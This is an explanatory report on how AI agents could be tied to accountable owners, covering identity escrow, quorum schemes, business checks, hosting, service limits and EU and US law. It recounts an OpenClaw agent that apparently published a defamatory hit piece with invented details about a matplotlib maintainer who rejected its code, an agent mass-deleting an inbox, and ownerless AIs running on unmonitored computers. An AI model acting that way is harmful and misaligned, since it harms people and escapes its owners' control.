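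A scheme limited to businesses would avoid part of this danger, because the state would gain no new register of private individuals. Each operator would still have a customer list, but the state would have to demand these lists firm by firm. This protects people less when operators are large, since a single demand to a company with hundreds of millions of users can reach as many people as some countries' national registers.

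### Whether the Chinese system is voluntary and whether it has launched

Chinese law does not currently require anyone to link an agent to this system. He and colleagues expect the practical pressure to grow as more services require proof, and they don't know whether future legislation will make it compulsory. They regard a voluntary credential as fundamentally different from compulsory registration, and would want to reassess the system if the law changed.

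A separate set of Chinese standards may become compulsory first. According to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), the national standards body plans to make its standards for agent identity codes mandatory after organizations pilot them. 每经网's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reports that officials held a ceremony in Beijing that July to mark the first issue of more than 2,000 such codes to agents in key industries. Requiring every agent to carry a code would not by itself require its owner to use the two-agency system, but it would make it harder to run an agent with no official identity.

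The planned launch date, the third quarter of 2026, has passed, and it is unclear whether the system is now in public use. Several similar projects have started, which makes them easy to confuse:

- On 18 September a centre in Xiamen began trial operation, offering registration and identity checks for agents. 新华网's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026) describes it as the second site, after Beijing, in a network linked to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute.
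- In October CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud introduced a platform that gives agents a "digital passport" based on domain names, certificates and a tamper-resistant log. IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) reports that it is available on Alibaba Cloud's website.

Neither report mentions the State Information Center or the Ministry of Public Security, so neither shows that the two-agency system has launched.

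Most of what outsiders know about that system comes from people with a stake in it. Yifan He runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it. His co-authors work for the State Information Center, CNNIC and the China Organization Data Service. The authors disclose these interests, admit more weaknesses than most promoters would, and have committed to reporting failures after launch. But outsiders can't inspect or reproduce the system, and the authors may have to withhold some figures as government data. They also warn against reading too much into a low number of traces, which could mean the system deters misuse or merely that few people use it.

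### Leaving the name with the user or with a quorum

He and colleagues compare their design with two alternatives. One leaves the identity with the user, as in the European Union's digital identity wallet. A person keeps signed credentials on their phone and chooses what to disclose. For example, they could prove to a hotel that they are over 18 without giving a name or date of birth. No central body needs to be able to connect the person's agents.

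For agents, He and colleagues see three problems with this approach. Users can choose to disclose nothing, which makes accountability voluntary. An agent may make thousands of decisions, and nobody will approve a disclosure for each. If a user commits fraud and refuses to cooperate, a court has no built-in way to get the name. A standing rule, such as "prove my age but never my name", could deal with the second problem. The third is less serious when an operator already knows who the user is.

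The wallet's privacy also depends partly on law. European law forbids credential issuers from tracking how people use the credentials without explicit permission. But with the formats in the current design, the issuer's signature on a credential looks the same each time the user shows it, so an issuer that obtained a hotel's records could recognize its signature and learn where the person had been. Giving each wallet many single-use copies of a credential would stop two hotels from matching signatures, but an issuer that kept a list of the copies could still recognize them.

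The other alternative is release by a quorum. Several independent holders each keep one share of a decryption key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to reveal a name. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The holders get the points (1, 12), (2, 17) and (3, 22), which lie on the line y = 7 + 5x. This line crosses the vertical axis at 7, so any two holders can draw it through their points and read off the secret. One holder alone can draw a line from their point to any height on the axis, so the point reveals nothing about the secret. If three holders must cooperate, a parabola replaces the line, because it takes three points to fix one. Real systems use remainders after division by a very large number, and the holders can usually decrypt a name together without assembling the key in one place.

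To see why a quorum is attractive, suppose each holder has a 10% chance of being willing to misuse its power and a 5% chance of failing to respond to a proper request, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Chance that misuse is possible | Chance that a proper trace fails |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 10% | 5% |
| Two agencies, both needed | 1% | About 10% |
| Any three of five holders | About 0.9% | About 0.1% |

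The quorum resists misuse about as well as the two agencies do in this example, and it fails far less often. Its protection is also mathematical, not just legal like the agencies', so one or two holders can't reveal a name even if ordered to. He and colleagues concede that a quorum is better at preventing abuse. They used the ministry's existing service because it already returned anonymous confirmations, and a quorum would have required rebuilding the national identity service. They add that the state would probably appoint the holders anyway. If one government can give orders to all five, their chances of misuse are no longer independent, and the 0.9% in the table rises towards the chance that this government abuses its power. A quorum works best if its holders answer to different authorities, such as a court, a privacy regulator and a consumer group.

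| Design | Who can connect an agent to a person | What it takes to learn the name | What a harmed hotel can do by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified operator | The operator | One order to the operator, or one leak | Contact the operator |
| Two agencies | Neither agency alone | Two orders from a legal authority | Block the agent and ask the authorities for a trace |
| Identity kept by the user | The user | The user's cooperation | Ask for proof of a particular fact |
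| Quorum | No single holder | Enough holders acting together | Block the agent and ask the holders for a trace |

He and colleagues suggest basing the choice on whom users have most reason to fear. If that is private companies, they favour escrow with the state, and if it is the state, they favour identity that users keep themselves. Where nothing constrains the authorities, they advise against building an escrow system at all. They also predict that countries with strong legal protections will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, splitting the agent economy along that line. A Portuguese hotel harmed by an agent registered in China would then depend on the Chinese authorities to trace the agent.

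The travel firm needs its customers' names to take payments and issue tickets. Putting those names in escrow as well would not protect customers from the firm, and police could still ask the firm for them directly. Escrow is most useful when no company already knows the user, as is usually the case when someone runs their own agent. For the firm's customers, the more useful protections are a fresh identifier for each session, early deletion and a narrow rule on who may ask for a name.

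## Agents with no verified business behind them

The travel firm is listed in a company register, has a list of its customers and, ideally, has someone who answers the phone at night. Many agents have no such firm behind them, or have one that the hotel can't see. A know-your-business (KYB) default faces a different problem in each of four cases.

A hobbyist can install free agent software on a home computer or a rented server and connect it to a language model. No business operates the agent, so there is nothing for a KYB check to verify. A dental practice that self-hosts the same software can still get a credential, like any other business that operates an agent.

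A criminal group can run its own agent. The default of having a verified business accountable for an agent affects the group only if it wants to use a service that requires a credential. In that case, it will probably present a front company, as some buyers of code-signing certificates did. The credential gives investigators a place to start, but the names on file may belong to stand-ins.

An agent that works inside its user's browser often has a business behind it, such as the company that sells the assistant, but the hotel doesn't learn that company's name. Loosemore explains that the service may receive the same cookies, account details and device signals as it would if the customer were clicking. Bot-detection software can sometimes infer automation, but it can't reliably establish that the customer authorized it. The hotel knows who the logged-in customer is but not who the operator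 is, which is the reverse of operator-level attribution. A rule could require such operators to announce their agents, but a hotel would have trouble noticing when one failed to.

An agent can also end up with nobody in charge. Its owner may die or forget about it, or a company may go bankrupt while its server still has months of prepaid rent. A KYB check then identifies whoever was originally responsible, who may no longer be able to stop the agent. If credentials expired unless a person renewed them, the agent would at least lose its good standing eventually. Hadfield and colleagues also consider AIs that have no human principal and might run themselves on poorly monitored computers, in which case a KYB check may not identify anyone.

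An ownerless agent still needs computing power, which usually costs money, so restricting its payments may be the best way to control it. Hadfield and colleagues discuss limiting agents' access to payment systems and freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. They worry that strict limits would drive such agents to cryptocurrencies, which have no identity checks and no way to reverse a payment. They think extending customer checks across the economy would be burdensome and hard to do uniformly. They suggest a better starting point would be for AI companies to train their models to refuse cryptocurrency transactions unless a human has explicitly asked for them. This would not affect models whose developers don't take part.

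| Case | Does a KYB default reach it? | Who else might be reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist's self-hosted agent | No | The owner, through the host, the model company or a platform where the agent has an account |
| Criminal group's agent | Only if the group presents a front company | Whoever the police can identify from payments and other records |
| Agent in the user's browser session | It can verify the operator, but the service doesn't see the name | The customer, whose account the service knows |
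| Agent with nobody in charge | At most, it leads to the last known owner | Whoever supplies or pays for its computing power |

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

OpenClaw is free agent software that spread quickly in early 2026. People install it themselves, connect it to language models of their choice and talk to it through messaging apps. Each agent has a "soul" document, a text file describing its personality, which both the owner and the agent can edit.

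In February an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published a hit piece on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains matplotlib. Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts and has about 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh described the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) and three later posts on the same blog.

- **31 January:** Someone opened an account for the agent on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to Longterm Wiki.
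- **10 February:** The agent submitted a change to matplotlib, with test results that showed a 36% speed-up.
- **11 February:** Shambaugh closed the submission, on the dating of Mossdorf, in *WTF* (2026). Matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to take part in any contribution. The agent searched the web for information about Shambaugh and published a 1,100-word post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and contained invented details.
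- **12 February:** Shambaugh made the case public. Nobody claimed the agent, which went on submitting code to other projects.
- **About 17 February:** The owner came forward anonymously. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and its GitHub account went quiet.

Before the agent's owner came forward, Shambaugh worked out a way to test any claim of ownership. The claimant would send him a unique code and then post the same code from one of the agent's accounts. Like a digital signature, this would prove control without revealing a name. The owner later showed control by publishing on the agent's blog, but has never been publicly named. Shambaugh found clues to the person's location and background and kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt.

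The Shamblog's last post on the case gives the owner's account. The agent was a "social experiment" in fixing bugs in scientific software. It had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept separate from the owner's files. The owner switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The owner gave very little guidance, with replies such as "you respond, dont ask me", and claimed not to have read the attack before the agent published it. The owner didn't explain why the agent kept running for six more days.

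Nobody can verify most of this. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the owner directed it and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. His best evidence for the first possibility is the activity record in The Shamblog's third post, which shows that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in.

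Shambaugh argues that it matters little whether a person ordered the harassment, because easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous either way. That is largely true for the victim. The difference matters more to whoever decides whether to uncover the agent's owner, since a court has a much stronger reason to demand a name after a deliberate attack than after a badly supervised experiment.

Shambaugh could not trace the owner himself, but the courts might have helped. GitHub had the account's sign-up details, and the companies that supplied the paid models had customers to bill. He could have sued an unnamed defendant and asked a court to order the companies to disclose what they had. That would have required a lawyer and probably taken months, and the companies might have had little more than an email address.

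This agent would have had no verified business name, and a working contact address might not have helped much either. The owner already knew how people had reacted, told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running. GitHub was the company best placed to step in, because it hosted the agent's blog and could have suspended its account. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account so that a public record would survive. He has called for rules on identifying agents, tracing their owners and holding the owners liable, and for platforms to enforce those rules.

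### How many agents run this way

Security companies count OpenClaw copies by scanning the internet for the software's control page. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) reports 21,639 exposed copies on 31 January. On 12 February, Constantinescu (2026) reported in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* that SecurityScorecard had counted more than 135,000. In late March, a security researcher ran a live check during an interview with VentureBeat and found almost half a million, up from 230,000 a week earlier.

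Some of that growth may come from differences between the scans. All of them also miss copies that the internet can't reach. OpenClaw is designed to run on the user's own device (*ASTELD*, 2026), and a home router normally blocks outside connections, so a hobbyist who leaves it that way won't appear in any scan. On the other hand, the scans include copies that nobody uses and copies that companies run.

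Interest in OpenClaw has since cooled. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that by the end of their study, work on the core software and new listings in its public registry of "skills", the add-on instructions for agents, had both fallen from their spring peaks. Capelouto (2026), in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China*, reports that the craze has faded in China because the software is hard to set up and the models are expensive to use.

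Nobody appears to have published the most important figure here, the share of all agents, or of all agent actions, with no operator behind them. The two shares could differ greatly. Suppose 100 million people use company-run assistants and half a million agents are self-hosted. The self-hosted agents are then about 0.5% of the total, but if each one works around the clock and takes 100 times as many actions as a company-run assistant, they produce a third of all actions.

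Exposed copies complicate tracing as well as counting. *ASTELD* cites reports that attackers could take over more than 15,000 of them directly through known flaws. Tracing an attack from such a copy would lead to someone who is also a victim and may have little to show an investigator. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) points out that privacy depends largely on how the owner sets up the agent, including whether it has any auditing controls. That suits owners who don't want a company reading their files, but it means no operator keeps logs for them.

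### Credentials for people who aren't businesses

If hotels and forums start to require IDs from AI agents, people who run their own agents will need an easy way to get those IDs. Otherwise, Chan and colleagues warn in *IDs for AI Systems*, these people will lose access or have to use an operator. They suggest following the model of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates to websites so that visitors can connect securely.

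Let's Encrypt issues website certificates without human involvement. A website's software requests a certificate and receives a random code. It puts the code at an agreed address on the site, and Let's Encrypt fetches it from there. If the code matches, the site gets its certificate, and the software renews it before it expires. The check establishes that the requester controls the web address, but the requester doesn't have to give a name.

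Agent software could do much the same by creating a pair of keys, showing that it controls a mailbox or a web address, and receiving a credential. Services could then recognize the agent when it returned, block it if necessary, and send complaints to its owner. Chan and colleagues would build this into the tools people already use to run AI systems, but leave the practical details to future work.

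This is easy for an honest hobbyist, but it is also easy for a spammer, who can get a new credential after each block. A forum could respond by limiting how much new agents can post. If it allowed a new agent ten posts in its first month, a spammer who wanted 10,000 posts that month would need 1,000 credentials. If each credential required a refundable €5 deposit, the spammer would have to put up €5,000 and would lose the deposits after a complaint. The hobbyist would put up €5, which would still exclude some teenagers and people without a bank card.

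A mailbox is also a poor emergency contact. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes Meta's director of AI safety, whose OpenClaw agent began mass-deleting her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. A hobbyist who is asleep or at work will be no better able to stop an agent.

Registering owners by name would help victims more. With an open register, Shambaugh could have looked up the agent's owner on 11 February, but so could every angry reader of his blog, including those who would have harassed the owner. It would also expose people who have broken no law, such as someone whose agent helps run an anonymous blog.

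The registry that Hadfield and colleagues describe would keep the owner's name from the public and give the agent a different pseudonym for each party it deals with. Each service could choose to ignore identity, confirm only that the agent is registered, or ask for more, such as proof of what the owner has authorized. Requirements would rise with the stakes, much as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Hadfield and colleagues think industry could start without a new law or government body.

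By that standard, submitting code to a volunteer project would probably require no identification, so the registry would have missed MJ Rathbun. Extending the requirement to such minor activities would mean checking the identity documents of everyone who experiments with an agent. The hobbyist would also give up more than the travel firm's customer, whose name stays with a firm that needs it anyway. The hobbyist's name would go to a new registry, with all the problems of identity escrow.

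Registered owners could also lend their IDs, though Chan and colleagues expect some to hesitate because a borrower could do lasting damage to the ID's reputation. An owner could instead use the ID to get something for someone else, like an adult buying alcohol for a minor. Chan and colleagues think this would be difficult to track or prevent.

### Hosts and providers of computing power

When the owner doesn't answer, a hotel can contact the company whose machine the agent runs on. Public records show which company holds the internet address a request came from and usually where to send complaints, and that company can look up who was renting the machine at the time. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, found that 98.6% of a sample of 2,500 exposed copies of OpenClaw ran on commercial hosts, whose abuse departments could notify the customers. The figure covers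 only copies that a scan could find. If an agent runs on a home computer, the hotel would have to contact the owner's internet provider.

The host can identify the server but not the agent, and it can't see what the agent did without looking through the customer's data. Its main remedy is to switch off the whole server, along with anything else the customer keeps on it, which a rival could exploit by sending false complaints. A server that rents for €5 a month also brings in too little to pay for much investigation. And the host can help only a victim who has an internet address to report, whereas Shambaugh saw only a GitHub account.

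Hosts could also check in advance who their customers are. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies run know-your-customer checks on customers who rent enough computing power to develop the most advanced AI models. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report certain large AI training runs. The department had not issued a final version by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule's AI provisions.

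China has gone further. Since 2017, its Cybersecurity Law has required companies that provide internet access or register domain names to collect their users' real identities. The large cloud companies ask for proof of identity before renting out servers in mainland China.

Checks on large customers would miss most hobbyists. An agent like MJ Rathbun needs only a small machine, because the language model usually runs on another company's computers. Any threshold that exempts a person renting a server for a family website will also exempt the agent's owner. If a host checked every customer, and one small customer in 200 ran an agent, the host would collect 200 people's documents for every agent owner it identified. Large-customer checks make more sense for a group that runs thousands of agents, because the group would use enough computing power for the host to notice.

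Checks may work better at the company that supplies the model than at the one that supplies the server. The model company has the customer's paying account, sees the text that the model reads and writes, and can cut the agent off. But it sees only the work that goes through its own model, and agents that run on downloaded models don't need such a company.

### Limits on the action itself

Loosemore advises public services and businesses to prepare for agents that arrive with no evidence, and to protect themselves by limiting what any visitor can do. He suggests setting a spending cap, asking the person again "are you sure?", giving a receipt and providing a way to undo the action. He also suggests that services treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, without assuming that a human performed the action.

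The Lisbon hotel could let each account reserve up to three rooms and require full payment for any more. It could message the customer's phone before confirming an unusual booking, and issue a receipt that allows free cancellation for a day. The faulty agent would have stopped at three rooms instead of 300, and the hotel wouldn't have needed to know who ran it, or even that it was an agent. Limits are the only response here that works in all four cases, including the agent in a browser session that looks exactly like its user.

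These measures also burden everyone who behaves well. A family booking 20 rooms for a wedding has to do it by phone. Customers who use an agent to avoid thinking about hotels still have to answer a confirmation message, which protects them only if it reaches them by a route the agent doesn't control. For someone who uses an agent because a disability makes websites hard to use, the confirmation may be the hardest step.

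Per-customer limits also can't deal with volume when every request is legitimate. Loosemore reports that objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% in one Dutch municipality after a commercial AI platform began filing them. The platform was filing for real people, each of whom may have been well within any sensible limit.

A service's limits mostly protect the service itself. Matplotlib's requirement for human involvement kept the agent's code out, but matplotlib couldn't control what the agent published on its own blog. A blog host could hold a new account's first posts for review, though this would restrict free expression somewhat. Taking down an attack after thousands of people have read it undoes much less of the harm than cancelling an unwanted hotel booking does. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side.

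### Whether the default binds mainly the law-abiding

A business with a reputation to protect will get its credential, while a criminal group will go without or buy a front company. This is why the invented coverage figures used earlier were 69% for accidents and 15% for deliberate harm. Critics can fairly say that the scheme mainly identifies those who would have come forward anyway, but it is still useful because honest firms also run faulty agents. Hobbyists, however, can't comply even though they have done nothing wrong.

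Defenders can reply that a missing credential is informative, but how informative depends on how many honest agents have one. For example, 1,000 of 100,000 agent requests might be abusive.

| Honest requests with a credential | Abusive requests with a credential | Honest requests without one | Abusive requests without one | Abusive share of those without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 19,800 | 800 | 3.9% |
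| 99% | 20% | 990 | 800 | 45% |
| 99% | 90% | 990 | 100 | 9% |

If *p* is the abusive share of all requests, and *h* and *a* are the shares of honest and abusive requests that carry a credential, the abusive share of requests without one is

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − h)]

While a fifth of honest requests still lack a credential, a service that refuses all requests without one turns away 19,800 honest requests to stop 800 abusive ones. Slowing these requests down or limiting what they can do makes more sense, and is close to what Chan and colleagues recommend. Once nearly every honest agent has a credential, not having one becomes a strong warning sign. Free automatic credentials would help more honest agents get one, but abusers could also get them easily, as in the last row. A missing credential would then be a weaker warning sign, and having one would be little evidence that an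 agent is honest.

Something similar happened with websites. As free certificates spread, browsers began to warn visitors about sites without them, and unencrypted sites became unusual. Fraudsters got certificates too, so a secure connection is now weak evidence that a site's operator is honest.

The calculation assumes that the hotel can tell agents from people. If it can't, requests from people, who also lack credentials, are counted with those from agents that have none. Adding 900,000 requests from people to the first row cuts the abusive share of requests without a credential from 3.9% to about 0.09%, which makes a missing credential practically worthless as a sign of abuse. Chan and colleagues suggest asking visitors who fail a test of being human for an ID, or restricting what they can do. They describe such tests as an interim measure, because software keeps getting better at passing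 them.

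## Who demands the credential and what a general requirement costs

A missing credential becomes a useful warning sign only once nearly every honest agent has one, and few operators will get one until somebody asks for it. Services, card networks, large buyers and legislators could all ask, but how hard each can push depends largely on what it loses when an agent without a credential goes elsewhere.

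### What it costs a service to say no

Tome (2026) reports in *Why We Need ‘Know Your Agent’ Standards Now* that Amazon's agreement with sellers and outside developers has covered AI agents since 4 March 2026. Automated systems must identify themselves as automated at all times, follow Amazon's policy for agents and stop using its services immediately if Amazon tells them to. Amazon can set such terms alone because few sellers can do without it. The agreement does not require an agent to prove which business runs it, but Amazon has less need for that proof because it already knows its sellers.

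A single hotel has much less power, because a guest it refuses can book next door. If it earns €40 from an honest booking and loses €200 on an abusive one, refusing every agent without a credential pays only if more than a sixth of those agents' bookings, about 17%, are abusive. If *m* is the profit on an honest booking and *d* the loss on an abusive one, the threshold is

m / (m + d)

In the invented example of 100,000 requests, abusive requests made up 3.9%, 45% and 9% of those without a credential in the three cases. Refusing all requests without a credential would be profitable only in the 45% case, which assumed that 99% of honest agents already had one. A hotel that considers only its own profit will therefore wait to refuse them until almost everyone else has complied.

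The threshold falls if some refused guests book another way. If half of them book by phone, the hotel loses only €20 for each honest booking it refuses, and refusal pays above 9%. The threshold falls much further when a single abusive transaction causes a large loss. If that loss is €2,000, refusal pays above 2%, so a bank or a jeweller has reason to demand credentials long before a hotel does.

A service can also encourage agents to use an ID without blocking those that lack one. Chan and colleagues suggest offering agents a special interface that requires an ID and works more reliably than clicking through web pages. Anyone could write a connector that skips the ID check, so they also suggest that the service itself slow down visitors without an ID. They made these suggestions in 2024, when agents struggled with ordinary web pages. Agents have since become much better at using web pages,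 so a special interface is now less of an incentive.

### The spread of HTTPS

HTTPS, which encrypts web connections, became normal without a law requiring it. Chan and colleagues credit public awareness of its benefits and joint pressure from browsers, search engines and other organizations. Google began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in search results in 2014, and Let's Encrypt started giving away certificates at the end of 2015. The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over HTTPS rose from 46% to 67% in 2017. In July 2018, Chrome began labelling every unencrypted page "Not secure".

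This is a good precedent for a free credential that proves control of a web address, such as a Web Bot Auth key, but a poor one for a know-your-business (KYB) check, because most of the certificates that spread so quickly contain no company name. The Extended Validation certificate is the closer parallel to KYB, and browsers stopped prominently displaying the company name it contains.

The pressure on websites also came from a different source, the few browser makers that controlled what nearly all visitors saw. A warning in Chrome reached every website at once. No company has that position between agents and services, though Cloudflare comes closest. If it required a credential by default from agents on its customers' sites, it might achieve in a year what individual hotels never would, but one company would then set the terms of entry for a large part of the web.

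Finally, a browser can always detect whether a page is encrypted, but a hotel often can't tell whether a request comes from a person or from an agent without a credential. It therefore doesn't know when to apply the warning.

### Card networks and large buyers

Card networks can change behaviour by changing who pays for fraud. In October 2015 the main American networks moved the cost of counterfeit-card fraud in shops to whichever of the shop or the bank had not adopted chip cards. No law required shops to buy new terminals, but a shop that kept its old one risked paying for the fraud. Many upgraded, and counterfeit fraud fell in the shops that did. Criminals moved to online purchases, where the chip gave no protection.

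A network could treat agents the same way, making the shop bear the loss from a disputed agent payment unless the agent had presented a valid operator credential. Shops can already see which agent is asking to pay under Visa's and Mastercard's agent schemes, so much of the required infrastructure exists. As with chip cards, some fraud would probably move to the unprotected route, in this case agents that use a customer's browser and look like the customer.

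Large buyers can make a credential a condition of their contracts. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) advises companies to require agent suppliers to address security, logging, incident notification and liability. Chan and colleagues expect that large corporations could exert strong pressure just by dealing less with AI systems that have no ID.

Governments are the largest buyers, and their contracts can make a voluntary standard mandatory. Most companies are free to ignore the technical standards written by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but defence contracts require contractors to follow its rules for protecting sensitive information. According to Tome, NIST published a concept paper in February 2026 on how existing standards for identity and access should apply to agents. He says it treats an agent like any other identity in a company's systems. That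 approach covers what an agent may do inside the organization that runs it, and a hotel would learn nothing from it unless the organization also disclosed its name to outsiders.

The same limit applies to an August 2026 call for agent identities by Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, which concerned government networks and did not propose a rule for the public. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), Cossa said that agents need broad access to work independently, which reverses the usual practice of giving every user as little access as possible. He thinks the government can manage this only if it starts with a common identity system, which its agencies lack. His office planned to begin testing tools in the autumn.

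### Law that already binds

The European Union has two laws that make someone name a responsible business, although neither mentions agent credentials.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, covers products, including software, that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product without proof of fault, and anyone who presents themselves as the manufacturer by putting their own name or trademark on a product counts as one. If the travel firm sells a supplier's agent under its own brand, it is probably the manufacturer, and Article 15 prevents it from excluding that liability in its terms of service.

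Article 8(3) concerns distributors, the companies that supply a product without having made or imported it. If a household agent bought from an online shop damages a family's home, and the family can't identify a liable company established in the Union, they can ask the shop to name one or to name the distributor that supplied the shop. If the shop does neither within one month, it is liable itself. The same rule applies in fewer circumstances to a marketplace that only connects buyers and sellers. Bird & Bird's *EU Revised Product Liability Directive 2024* explains that the marketplace must have led the average consumer to believe that it, or a trader under its control, was the supplier.

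This gives distributors a reason to find out who is behind the agents they sell, but they don't have to run a KYB check. A name is enough, even if the company turns out to have no money. The hotel an agent deals with is not a distributor, so the rule gives it no new duty to ask who is behind the agent.

Under the directive, a company also benefits from being identifiable. A victim has three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and which company could be liable, so a clear name on the agent can start that period earlier. If a claimant has a plausible case and the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as logs, the court presumes that the product was defective. A firm that deleted its logs before any claim has none to disclose, but a court can still presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult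 and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

Many agent incidents fall outside the directive because it covers only death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of private data. Only natural persons can claim. A customer whose family photographs were wiped by an agent might have a claim, but the Lisbon hotel has none because it is a company that lost money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same limit for businesses that sell agents under their own brand, and contrasts it with JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, an exclusion that probably covers much of what hobbyists share.

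Claimants will sue under the national laws that put the directive into effect, and many countries were running late in passing them. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, and five, including Portugal, with no known public progress.

For financial losses, victims mostly depend on contracts and ordinary national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Incidents involving agents have revived the idea. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) includes an interview with the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps the withdrawal left, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers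 are split over bringing such rules back.

The Digital Services Act is closer to KYB. Under Article 30, an online marketplace must collect a trader's details before the trader may sell to consumers there. CCPC's *The Digital Services Act*, a guide by the Irish consumer regulator, lists them:

- name, address, telephone number and email address
- a copy of an identification document
- payment account details
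- the trade register and registration number
- a self-certification that the trader will offer only lawful products or services

The law firm Freshfields calls this a "know your business customer" rule and notes that the marketplace must make "best efforts" to assess whether the information is reliable and complete. The duty took effect on 17 February 2024, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It would cover a company that sells agents to consumers through a marketplace, but not an agent that buys something there, because the agent's operator is not the trader. The list also omits beneficial owners, so a nominee director could pass the check.

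### What is still only proposed

The most detailed proposal in the United States is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026 after publishing a draft in June. It is pending in the Senate Commerce Committee. The draft, the US Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would require online platforms with more than 50 million American customers to let users appoint an agent to shop, post and manage accounts for them. The agent's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency.

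Most schemes would penalize agents that have no credential, while this one would reward registered agents with a right of entry that platforms now withhold. A platform could turn away an unregistered provider's agent, or one that repeatedly facilitated fraud. If it refused an agent on security grounds, it would have to give its reasons, report the refusal to the FTC and allow time, provisionally 14 days, to fix the problem. The provider could appeal.

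The draft counts a person who runs an agent only for themselves as a provider. A hobbyist would therefore have to register with a federal agency before using the new interface, which is more than any hotel is likely to require. The FTC could accept a self-attestation, and it or an approved certifier would evaluate each registration within 180 days. The draft is unclear on whether the agent may start work before the evaluation is finished.

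It is also unclear how far the bill would protect users' names. CyberScoop reports that providers would have to link each agent to the identity of its human operator. The draft's provisions on technical standards call for verifying the agent's identity and registration status, and for a way to check that a user delegated the task. A provider could meet these requirements without showing the platform the user's name, but the FTC would settle the point in later rules. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not allocate losses when an authenticated agent exceeds its authority.

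Two other American bills have narrower aims. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, seeks national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). Under the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, programs that collect web pages for generative AI would have to identify themselves accurately and disclose their purpose, as the Office of Rep. Gus Bilirakis explains in *Bilirakis, Lee and Foushee Introduce Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act*.

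AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission* reports that a version of the second bill passed in New York. The New York State Senate text comes close to operator-level naming by requiring a program that visits a covered news site to state the software's name and version and the company behind it. But the program gives this information in the user-agent string, a line of text that any program can copy.

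Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agents in January 2026. It recommends that organizations limit what their agents can access, assign responsibility to particular people and give agents identities that the organization can trace. Like NIST's work, it mainly concerns control within the organization.

| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | What it asks about identity |
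|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 30 | Binding since February 2024 | Marketplaces collect details of the traders who sell there |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, through national laws | Distributors name a responsible company or supplier, or become liable |
| Amazon's seller agreement | Binding by contract since March 2026 | Agents declare that they are automated |
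| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary | Organizations can trace their own agents |
| NIST concept paper | Early work on standards | Companies manage agents like other identities |
| AI AGENT Act | In a Senate committee | Providers register with the FTC to gain access |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Introduced in the House | Standards for identifying agents inside networks |
| Stealth Bot Prohibition Act | In a House committee; a version passed in New York | Web-collecting programs identify themselves |

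The American federal bills will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. China's system for binding agents to verified owners is also voluntary so far. None of these measures, binding or proposed, would require a verified business behind every agent.

### Google's identity check for Android developers

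No government has tried such a requirement for agents, but Google has announced something similar for phone apps. In August 2025 it said that certified Android devices would install apps only from developers whose identity it had verified, including apps from outside its own store. Google planned to start in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and expand worldwide from 2027.

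A full account has a one-time fee of $25. An organization also needs a D-U-N-S number, a business identifier from the private company Dun & Bradstreet, which is free but can take weeks to arrive. Google justified the plan with an analysis that found over 50 times more malware in apps from internet sources than in its own store. Google compared the check to an airport ID check, which is separate from bag screening.

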